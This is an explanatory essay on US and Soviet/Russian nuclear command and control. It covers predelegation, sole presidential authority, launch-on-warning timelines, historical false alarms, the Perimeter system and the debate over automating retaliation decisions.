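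Little public information is available about predelegation after 1968. Feaver and Geers mention a reported plan in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions, but planners were still debating predelegation in the 1980s. The National Security Archive cites studies by Bruce Blair indicating that it continued until at least the late 1980s. According to Knight-Boyle, the head of NORAD had advance authority to use low-yield weapons for air defense until 1992. Bill Clinton reportedly rolled back what remained.

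Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents eventually ended all predelegation. Feaver and Geers say the public does not know whether any of it survives. Burr agrees, and suggests that plans to keep the president's successors alive may have replaced it. The evidence supports this more cautious view, because the end of NORAD's authority does not show whether other predelegated authority also ended. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, they kept parts secret, apparently because the Pentagon said some of the text related to current war plans.

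### The case for and against predelegation

The main argument for predelegation is that it defeats decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces. Feaver and Geers compare it with two alternatives. The first is the constitutional line of succession, under which power passes to the vice president, the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Many of them might be dead or out of contact, and few would know the war plans.

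The other alternative is "devolution", in which command passes to the secretary of defense and then down through the military ranks. It is faster but legally doubtful, and it could produce "multiple presidents" if communications failed, recovered and failed again. Notes from a 1964 White House meeting, held while the vice presidency was vacant, put Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara next after the vice president, although the speaker of the House was next by law.

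Predelegation avoids this confusion. The president's advance instructions replace the missing order and make the commander's action lawful. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack.

The main objection to predelegation is that a commander equipped to act alone can make an unauthorized order look valid. An honest commander could also make the mistake McNamara feared, and nuclear weapons would then be used with authorization but in error.

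As a rough illustration, suppose each commander has a 30% chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 0.1% chance of wrongly ordering a strike during a crisis. If only one commander has advance permission to order a strike, there is a 30% chance that someone with authority survives. With seven, that chance rises to about 92%, but the chance of a wrongful strike rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

If the chance of a decapitating attack in that crisis is 1%, the six extra commanders raise the chance of a needed retaliation by about 0.6 percentage points. They raise the chance of a wrongful strike by about the same amount. (All these figures are illustrative, and they assume that the commanders act and survive independently.)

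Predelegation can also serve as a deterrent, because an enemy who knows that killing the president would not prevent retaliation has less reason to try. But the U.S. government kept it so secret that the first published references appeared only in the early 1980s. The United States therefore accepted the risks of predelegation while giving up much of the deterrent benefit. Feaver and Geers point out, however, that publishing too much detail would have helped an enemy defeat the system.

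They find the case for predelegation stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear missiles for shooting down bombers. These must be fired quickly to be useful, and they would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory, so an unauthorized shot would be less likely to start a wider war.

### Why control tightened

Distrust of military commanders explains Truman's choices well but the later changes less well, because Eisenhower trusted his senior commanders and the Joint Chiefs supported the 1968 revision. General Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". His account describes a shared change of mind more than civilians overruling the generals.

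Worry about allies led to the first permissive action links (PALs) but had much less influence on predelegation. Alliance commitments, however, encouraged advance permission, because NATO planned in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. NATO moved away from an automatic nuclear response in 1967, and President Johnson did the same in the Furtherance instructions a year later.

Concern about accidents influenced the officials who wanted change. McNamara raised the possibility of an accidental explosion in 1963, and Clifford mentioned an accidental attack in 1968. But this concern cannot explain the timing by itself, since Johnson renewed the instructions in 1964 with McNamara's support.

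The growth of the Soviet arsenal is a better explanation for the change in 1968. Burr notes that the Soviet Union by then had a large retaliatory force. A commander who launched everything in response to a limited attack would have risked the destruction of American cities that might otherwise have survived.

Eisenhower had given advance permission because commanders might have no time or reliable way to ask. Better satellites, radars and command aircraft later made tighter control practical, because a president could more often receive a warning and send an order. These systems did not end the danger of decapitation, which still worried planners in the 1980s.

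Missile submarines made predelegation on land less necessary. A submarine that survives an attack can wait for the president's successor to take office, so a general on land has less reason to fire immediately. But controls at sea stayed unusually loose, since submarine crews could launch without an outside code until 1997.

Soviet retaliatory power and the fear of accidents seem to have motivated tighter control, and better communications made it possible. This explanation is tentative for the years after 1968, because most of the relevant documents are still secret.

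### Did the United States put "never" first?

Kos and Gibbons describe American practice as a pendulum with a long-term trend toward stricter control. Several major decisions, however, put "always" ahead of "never".

| Decision | Demand it favored | Effect on the other demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian custody, 1946–1948 | Never | Little loss of readiness, since bombers needed weeks to mobilize |
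| Predelegation, from 1956 | Always | Several commanders could order nuclear use |
| Armed bombers constantly in the air, until 1968 | Always | Crashes with nuclear weapons on board |
| PALs in Europe, from 1962 | Never | The Joint Chiefs feared delay, but locks made it easier to disperse weapons |
| Minuteman unlock codes kept in launch centers, until 1977 | Always | Crews needed no secret code from outside |
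| Missile submarines without an outside code, until 1997 | Always | A crew acting together could launch |

"Never" usually took priority when meeting it reduced readiness only slightly. When the two demands conflicted directly, "always" often took priority until new technology or the end of the Cold War eased the conflict. Military resistance also delayed some controls for years after civilian leaders had endorsed them.

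Blair argued that readiness took priority in practice. The National Security Archive credits him with showing that the high-alert, quick-response posture that had developed alongside predelegation outlasted the Cold War. In a 2020 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that the Clinton administration rolled back predelegation but left the codes distributed in military custody. If he was right, commanders kept much of their ability to use nuclear weapons after losing the authority to do so.

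High alert is a serious objection to the idea that the United States put "never" first. A missile on alert can still require a code from outside, as Minuteman missiles have since 1977, so high alert does not by itself make it easy for a crew to launch without an order. It does make a mistaken order more dangerous, because the missiles can leave before anyone discovers the error. The claim that "never" came first is therefore fairly accurate for unauthorized use by missile crews since 1977, but much weaker for mistaken authorized use.

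### One person at the top

Sole authority exempts the president from the two-person rule. This arrangement protects civilian control against a rogue general but does little to restrain a reckless or confused president.

Military law provides a partial check, because officers must refuse an illegal order. In practice, probably only the senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. Missile crews would assume that their superiors had already checked the order. An officer who wrongly refused a lawful order in wartime could face the death penalty.

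Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner, is not very worried that a president would start a nuclear war on an ordinary day. But he told Knight-Boyle that there is little protection against "the president being erratic in a war", when a strike is easier to justify. For example, he thinks a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be legal if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans.

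Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order, although he had no legal power to require this. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Donald Trump ordered a strike. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither man could have lawfully vetoed a valid order, and waiting for either of them might have delayed a response to a real attack.

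Defenders of sole authority argue that only one person can decide quickly enough when missiles are on their way. The president is also elected, unlike the secretary of defense, the usual candidate for a second vote. Knight-Boyle doubts that the president's own appointee would be much of a check. She also warns that the United States might be unable to respond if the second person were dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree.

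If the president needed agreement from only one of several officials, the risk of having no second person to reach would be much smaller. If, for illustration, each of five officials independently had a 30% chance of being unreachable, the chance that all five were unreachable would be about 0.2%. But this would not make the officials independent of the president or answer the constitutional objection to giving them a veto.

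Kos and Gibbons suggest that carrying the responsibility alone may have made presidents more cautious. They write that no president has seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons first against another nuclear-armed state. However, they also report that Nixon later said he had considered nuclear use four times, once over border disputes involving China, which already had nuclear weapons. Even if the claim were true, it would cover fewer than 15 presidents, and Kos and Gibbons accept that it would not rule out first use by a future one.

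### Proposals for a second vote

The argument from speed is strongest when an attack is under way and much weaker when the president wants to strike first and no attack is imminent. Most proposals concentrate on the second case.

| Proposal | Who else would be involved | When it would apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, reintroduced in January 2025 by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu | Congress, through a declaration of war | First use |
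| Nuclear First Strike Security Act, introduced in May 2025 by Representative Scott Peters | The secretary of defense, who would certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal | First use |
| Proposal by the legal and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The secretary of defense, who would certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general, who would certify that it was legal | Except under enemy attack |
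| Option raised by Kos and Gibbons, 2025 | A few members of Congress, who would join the deliberations | First use, when there is time |

Knight-Boyle objects that the line between first use and retaliation is hard to draw. Officials might disagree about whether an attack was imminent, which could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. Presidents have also often used force without a declaration of war. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, but she presents this as a reason to eliminate them.

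Her objections are stronger against a rule that would apply while missiles might be in flight than against one limited to a first strike that a president has days to consider. Delaying such a strike would rarely threaten the country's ability to retaliate and would give advisers time to challenge a mistaken or reckless decision.

Neither 2025 bill has become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. Knight-Boyle thinks that such a bill is unlikely to pass both houses even in favorable political conditions, and that no president is likely to accept limits voluntarily. A 2023 poll found that 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* considers a limit on first strikes possible but changes to retaliation policy unlikely.

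## Launch on warning and the time to decide

The deadline that defenders of sole authority cite depends partly on missile flight times and partly on the choice to fire back before or after the attack lands.

### Four ways to respond

A government that detects incoming missiles can respond in four main ways:

- Launch on warning: it fires after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads arrive.
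- Launch under attack: it fires a little later, once it has stronger evidence that the attack is real.
- Riding out: it waits until the attack is over and retaliates with whatever has survived.
- Deciding under attack: the president gives the order while the missiles are in flight, but the forces wait a few hours before carrying it out, so that the president can still cancel it.

People define "launch under attack" differently. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis also uses it for a launch before the first warheads land. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American command systems, uses it for a launch after the first explosions. The difference matters because an explosion is much better proof of an attack than a sensor reading.

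American officials disagreed about launch on warning from the start. Robert McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he was secretary of defense, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command said that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to one Soviet threat but was politically unacceptable. By 1979 the war plan included a launch-under-attack option. Ronald Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would.

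In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) calls this having the option without the policy, which is still the American position. Hays writes that US plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and riding out an attack, and that the government deliberately leaves adversaries guessing. Nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and defenders of the current posture cited by the Council on Foreign Relations say that American forces can withstand a first attack. But Knight-Boyle argues that keeping missiles on high alert in vulnerable silos creates a "use-it-or-lose-it" mindset that may push a president toward launching. According to Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, a Pentagon review now under way will recommend more limited nuclear options. Adding these would not by itself remove the option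 to launch on warning.

Russia's practice is harder to document. The National Security Archive reads remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence of a launch-on-warning posture. Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. The policy allows a launch on warning without committing Russia to one. Russia also has submarines and mobile land-based missiles that could survive an attack.

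Deciding under attack is so far only a proposal, although bombers, which can turn back, already offer a limited version of it.

### Counting the minutes

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Blair (2007) gives a range of 12 to 30 minutes for incoming missiles. The shorter times apply to missiles fired from nearby submarines.

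To save the American silo-based missiles, the president must decide to launch them minutes before impact. A 1975 RAND Corporation study estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Sending the order would take about one minute, firing the missiles about two, and the climb about four. The table works backward from these figures, with illustrative times for assessment and briefing.

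| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | By minute 1 | By minute 1 |
| Officers assess the warning and set up a conference | Minutes 1–8 | Minutes 1–3 |
| Aides reach the president, and commanders explain the options | Minutes 8–15 | Minutes 3–5 |
| The president decides | Minutes 15–23 | No time left |
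| The command center sends the order | Minutes 23–24 | Minutes 5–6 |
| Crews fire | Minutes 24–26 | Minutes 6–8 |
| American missiles climb clear | Minutes 26–30 | Minutes 8–12 |

Radars would pick up the land-based missiles about 10 minutes after launch, while aides were still trying to reach the president.

In the land-based case, the president has eight minutes to decide, which fits the common estimate of less than ten. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates can differ this much because every minute spent checking the warning leaves the president one minute less to decide. In this example, five more minutes of checking would leave the president three.

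If the missiles come from a submarine, the president has no time to decide. But the silos are far inland, and a submarine might first target Washington and the bomber bases, so the president could die well before the country lost its missiles. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that William Odom, a White House military aide, took the early-morning call, found it "chilling", and wondered what to do with the "remaining four or five minutes".

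American submarines at sea face no such deadline, because they could launch hours or days after an attack. The time pressure comes from the silos, the bombers on the ground and the command system.

### What newer weapons change

Land-based missiles are no faster than they were in the 1960s, and the United States now detects them earlier. Its first missile-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, while satellites give 25 to 30. Newer weapons mostly make the warning harder to interpret. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course after separating from their rockets, so officers may be unable to tell what they are aimed at. Other missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and officers cannot tell which from sensor data. Hays adds that hypersonic missiles fired from shorter range might leave only minutes to respond.

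Attacks on satellites could undo the gain in warning time. Without its warning satellites, the United States would again depend on its radars, with roughly half the notice and only one of its two independent kinds of sensor. John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the current satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is adding many more sensors in different orbits, which will be harder to destroy. But some will supply lower-quality data, and Hays asks how much weight officials should give it when they decide whether to wake the president.

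Missile defenses could either lengthen or shorten the time to decide. Ford argues that defenses and tougher communications would make riding out an attack more credible, so leaders would have less reason to hurry. But a rival might plan to fire earlier if it feared that an American first strike would leave it too few missiles to get through a shield such as Golden Dome, which Donald Trump announced in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) makes a similar objection to "damage limitation", the American requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they launch. A government that believes its missiles are about to be destroyed has a strong reason to use them.

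### The main false alarms

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | How long it lasted | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Simulated attack data on live NORAD displays | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| June 3, 1980 | Two, then 200 submarine missiles | A faulty computer chip | About half an hour | No sensor had detected anything |
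| September 26, 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds toward Soviet satellites | Minutes | Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false |
| January 25, 1995 | A possible missile off Norway | A scientific rocket | Minutes | Its path led away from Russia |

People usually attribute the 1979 alarm to a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because test software somehow passed into the regular warning display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* says investigators could not reproduce the failure. A later posting by the National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

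The best-known story about this alarm comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later secretary of defense. According to Gates, Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. He called a third time to cancel the warning, a minute before Brzezinski planned to wake President Carter. Other accounts put the November alarm in mid-morning, so Gates may have been describing one of the 1980 alarms.

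The June 1980 alarms came from routine messages in which NORAD's computers reported how many missiles they had detected. The number was normally zero, but a failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that the command centers displayed different numbers of missiles at different times, which was a clue that the alarm was false. NORAD kept the same computers running to find the fault, and it returned on June 6. Bomber crews were then told to wait for direct sensor data or for NORAD to express confidence in a warning.

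Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning center when its computers reported one American launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, he said he had reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing. Petrov could not have launched a missile himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. His reasoning was also risky, because a small strike on Moscow meant to kill the Soviet leaders might have looked much like what he saw.

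Norway had told Russia in advance about the rocket it launched in 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase. Relations with the United States were good at the time, and specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching a nuclear strike.

Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, warned him that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. He argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the system's design.

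Starting the bombers' engines protected the planes from a surprise attack, but it could also have made matters worse, because Soviet officers who noticed might have taken it for preparation to strike. When reporters asked about such a "chain reaction" in 1980, a defense official would not rule it out.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The same alarm can be almost certainly false in peacetime but have an even chance of being real in a crisis. Let r be the number of real attacks per year, d the chance that the system detects one, and f the number of serious false alarms per year. Bayes's theorem then gives the chance that an alarm is real as rd / (rd + f).

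The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is one serious false alarm per decade (f = 0.1), one real attack per thousand years (r = 0.001), and a 99% chance of detecting an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then 0.00099 / 0.10099, or about 1%. If a crisis raises the rate of attack to one per decade (r = 0.1) and changes nothing else, that probability rises to 0.099 / 0.199, or about 50%.

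A crisis alarm is therefore less likely to be false than a peacetime one, but much more likely to mislead. In peacetime, officers expect an alarm to be false and look for the fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes officers' skepticism in 1979 to low tension. In a crisis, everyone already fears an attack, and the alarm seems to confirm it. A president willing to launch at 40% confidence that an attack is real would ignore every peacetime alarm in this example and act on every crisis alarm, half of which would be false.

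A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces, test equipment and watch their screens more nervously. If false alarms rose to one a year, the chance that a crisis alarm was real would fall from 50% to about 9%. A leader who considers the greater danger of attack but not the increase in false alarms will trust the alarm too much.

A second sensor can remove much of the doubt about a warning. Suppose radars detect 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms, independently of the satellites.

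| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in peacetime | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, and radars confirm it | 50% | 99% |
| Satellite alarm, but radars see nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

This makes it extremely valuable to wait for radar data. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might launch before the data arrives, and a missile from a nearby submarine might leave no time to wait.

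The table also depends on the sensors being independent. A contractor's report from the 1970s called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal", but the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in the computers between the sensors and the commanders, where one error could corrupt everything on the screen. The check worked because people could contact the sensor sites directly.

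The always/never dilemma begins in the sensors, because better engineering cannot eliminate false alarms. According to a 2011 Strategic Command document examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero. More false reports are deliberately accepted when warning troops overseas of short-range missiles, so that the warnings arrive faster. In a peacetime example, raising detection from 99% to 99.9% while doubling false alarms would halve the chance that an alarm was real, to about 0.5%.

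### Does less time require automation?

Short deadlines lead to an argument for giving machines more of the decision. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack could destroy a country's land-based missiles, or its leaders, within 30 minutes or less.
2. The country must be able to launch those missiles before they are destroyed.
3. New weapons are cutting the time below what people need to check a warning, confer and decide.
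4. Machines can do this work faster and at least as reliably.
5. Therefore machines should take over the work, including, if necessary, the decision to launch.

The first premise is true. The third premise is true for missiles launched from nearby submarines and for a country that has lost its satellites, but much less so for land-based missiles, whose flight time has barely changed.

The fourth premise combines sorting sensor data with judging whether a launch is a threat. Software may be good at the sorting, but Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that an AI system may lack the political context needed to make the judgment. That context accounts for the whole difference between 1% and 50% in the example above. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to test the system on simulations.

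Even if all four premises were true, they would not support the whole conclusion. Faster assessment would leave more time for the president to think. Hays argues that clearer warning data from AI could allow longer conferences with more people.

People can also behave somewhat like machines under time pressure. Blair describes much of the existing process as "quasi-automatic", with people going to war by checklist. A president with three minutes and a short menu of options exercises less judgment than the phrase "human decision" suggests.

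### Removing the deadline

The second premise, that the missiles must be launched before they are destroyed, is a policy choice. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, notes in a study of decision time that outside events create some of the time pressure but that the United States can relieve it.

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes a way to do so. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, starts from four possible outcomes:

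| | The president launches at once | The president does not launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack is real | The United States retaliates | The United States may fail to retaliate |
| The attack is not real | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake | A close call |

He thinks an uncertain president with only minutes to choose could easily start a war by mistake or fail to respond to a real attack. Under his proposal, the president could order submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles to respond a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. The president could still launch immediately if the attack was beyond doubt.

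The forces would have to treat silence as permission to attack, so after a false alarm they would attack by mistake if the president could not reach them to cancel the order. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely because it would require a false warning, a launch order and the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor at hand. His estimate assumes peacetime. In a conventional war, bombing or a cyberattack might already have damaged communications just when a false alarm would be most convincing. Requiring a second message to confirm the order would remove this danger, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by cutting communications.

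The main objection to delaying a response is that land-based missiles would still be in their silos when the enemy warheads arrived. Winnefeld accepts that most would probably be lost. He would keep land-based missiles for immediate launch and as insurance against a technical failure in other weapons. They would be weak insurance in a delayed response, however, because if a fault disabled the submarines' warheads, most of the missiles meant to replace them would already have been destroyed.

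How much this loss matters depends on what the missiles are for. Submarines can be used to punish an attacker later, but missiles meant to limit damage have to strike before the enemy fires the rest of its weapons. Odom doubted in 1979 that even a quick launch would limit damage, since the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". His argument is strong if the enemy has fired everything at once, but weaker if it has held missiles back.

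A promise never to launch on warning would also make the silos a more attractive target. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of a quick launch made attacking them "relatively risky and unattractive". Winnefeld's plan preserves that possibility, but a president who felt certain that a false alarm was a real attack could still launch.

The reply to the argument from speed is fairly strong for the United States, because its submarines can retaliate without the silo-based missiles. It is weaker for a country that keeps most of its weapons on land. It also depends on someone being alive and in contact to give the first order, and a missile from a nearby submarine could prevent that.

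## Automatic retaliation after the leaders are lost

A government might also automate retaliation so that it happens when nobody is left to order it. Speed matters little here, because the machine could act an hour after the attack, as long as it and some of the missiles had survived.

A fail-safe force does not launch when it loses its link to the leadership, but a fail-deadly force may. The table starts with a fail-safe arrangement and ends with the most fail-deadly one.

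| Arrangement | What follows a broken link | Who decides after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American missile crew that needs an outside code | No launch | Nobody |
| Britain's letters of last resort | The submarine captain opens the prime minister's letter | The captain, following the letter |
| American predelegation | A commander may order a strike if an attack meets the stated conditions | The commander |
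| The Soviet Perimeter system, with officers in charge | Officers in a bunker may send the launch order if nuclear weapons have exploded | The officers |
| A fully automatic system | Sensors and computers trigger the launch | Nobody |

A British letter of last resort may reportedly tell the submarine captain not to fire, so even a fail-deadly force might not retaliate. The fail-deadly arrangements also require evidence of an attack, because otherwise a cut cable could start a war.

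### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners worried more about being unable to order a launch than about losing all their weapons. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a document estimating that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack. The surviving launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, but only if they received a launch order.

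Perimeter was a backup way of sending that order. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman traced its history to the late 1970s, when a dispute over new missiles in Europe was growing. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals in November 1983, trying to get a radio signal out through the mountain. He succeeded, so commanders might be able to direct a nuclear war from a bunker there. Perimeter entered service in 1985 or 1986, depending on the account.

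Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests the following sequence:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. After a warning of attack, the top political and military leaders could hold a conference call and send a "preliminary command". This made a launch possible but did not order one.
3. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still alive could order retaliation or decide against it.
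4. If the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone, a reserve command post could give the order. It also had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded.
5. Perimeter's command missiles took off and broadcast the order directly to the silos, bypassing any headquarters that the attack had destroyed.

The sensors reportedly measured light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. Their readings could contribute to a launch only after the leaders had sent the preliminary command, so an earthquake before then could not have set one off.

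### Did people stay in the system?

The Soviet Union had command missiles that could broadcast launch orders, but former Soviet officials gave contradictory answers about whether a machine could fire them without a person's approval. The popular account of Dead Hand, in which a machine could destroy the United States after everyone in the Soviet command was dead, depends on that question. The missiles' existence does not prove this account, because the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders.

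*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes interviews with several former Soviet officials. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a working system would launch all the remaining missiles with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

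Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had earlier told the interviewer that the trigger worked.

Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were "too dangerous and unreliable" (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Several other interviewees said the trigger was in place for use in a crisis.

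Documents from the period favor Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts. Podvig finds that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during high tension and telling the enemy they had done so. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have been describing the design, or confusing the trigger with the command missiles.

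Soviet officers therefore probably kept the final decision. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have decided whether to fire the command missiles. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom they had. If their orders were to fire whenever the conditions were met, they would have exercised much less judgment than their presence suggests.

Less is known about Perimeter today. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. He also mentions an unconfirmed claim that it runs on artificial intelligence software. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to "Dead Hand" in an online threat, and Donald Trump responded that he was moving two nuclear submarines. The exchange revealed nothing about how the system works. Podvig thinks the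 basic Soviet procedure may well survive, since Russia's geography has not changed, but he accepts that some of it may be different.

### An American dead hand

Writing in *War on the Rocks* in 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an automated response system for the United States. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes their argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the country "may need to develop something that might seem unfathomable", an automated system using AI.

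Few scholars agree with them. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear forces, still insist that a person must decide on targets and launches. Schwartz and Horowitz collect several objections to automating nuclear use:

- Automated systems fail. Faulty flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.
- Engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war with which to train or test a system.
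- Biased data produces biased results. A Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike received selective information that confirmed its users' fears.
- People may trust a machine too much, or be too slow to stop it. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes.
- An enemy could hack the system to cause a launch or prevent one.

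Some of these objections apply more to missile warning than to retaliation after the leaders are dead. A system that waited for nuclear explosions would not have responded to the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Hacking and the lack of realistic tests are serious problems for either kind of system.

The case for the proposal also depends on whether the United States needs such a machine. American submarines can survive an attack, and several aircraft can replace a destroyed headquarters. The remaining danger is that nobody with the authority to use them survives. Predelegation would address this by giving a general the authority to act. An automatic system would remove the danger of a rogue general because nobody would hold that authority, but it would also remove the chance that a general would notice something wrong.

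### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Lowther and McGiffin assume that certain retaliation would deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz test the related idea that an automated threat is more believable because a leader cannot back out of it. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car and can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

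Participants in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first warning did not mention nuclear weapons, but participants then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one if NATO ignored him. In some versions of the threat Putin would make the final decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

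In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat without automation. The next table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
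| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO acted | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher: 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher: support for defying it was about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

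Participants in the first study were told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study left this phrase out, which made it a harder test. The result for members of Parliament is the most relevant to policy but also the oddest, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or found it easier to justify backing down to one. The effect was also small, at 0.18 points on the original 7-point scale.

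These experiments are weak evidence about Perimeter. The imaginary Russian system would have started a nuclear war over conventional air strikes, whereas Perimeter would act only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that, since Soviet generals disagreed about whether their own trigger existed. Finally, survey participants do not face the consequences of defying a nuclear threat.

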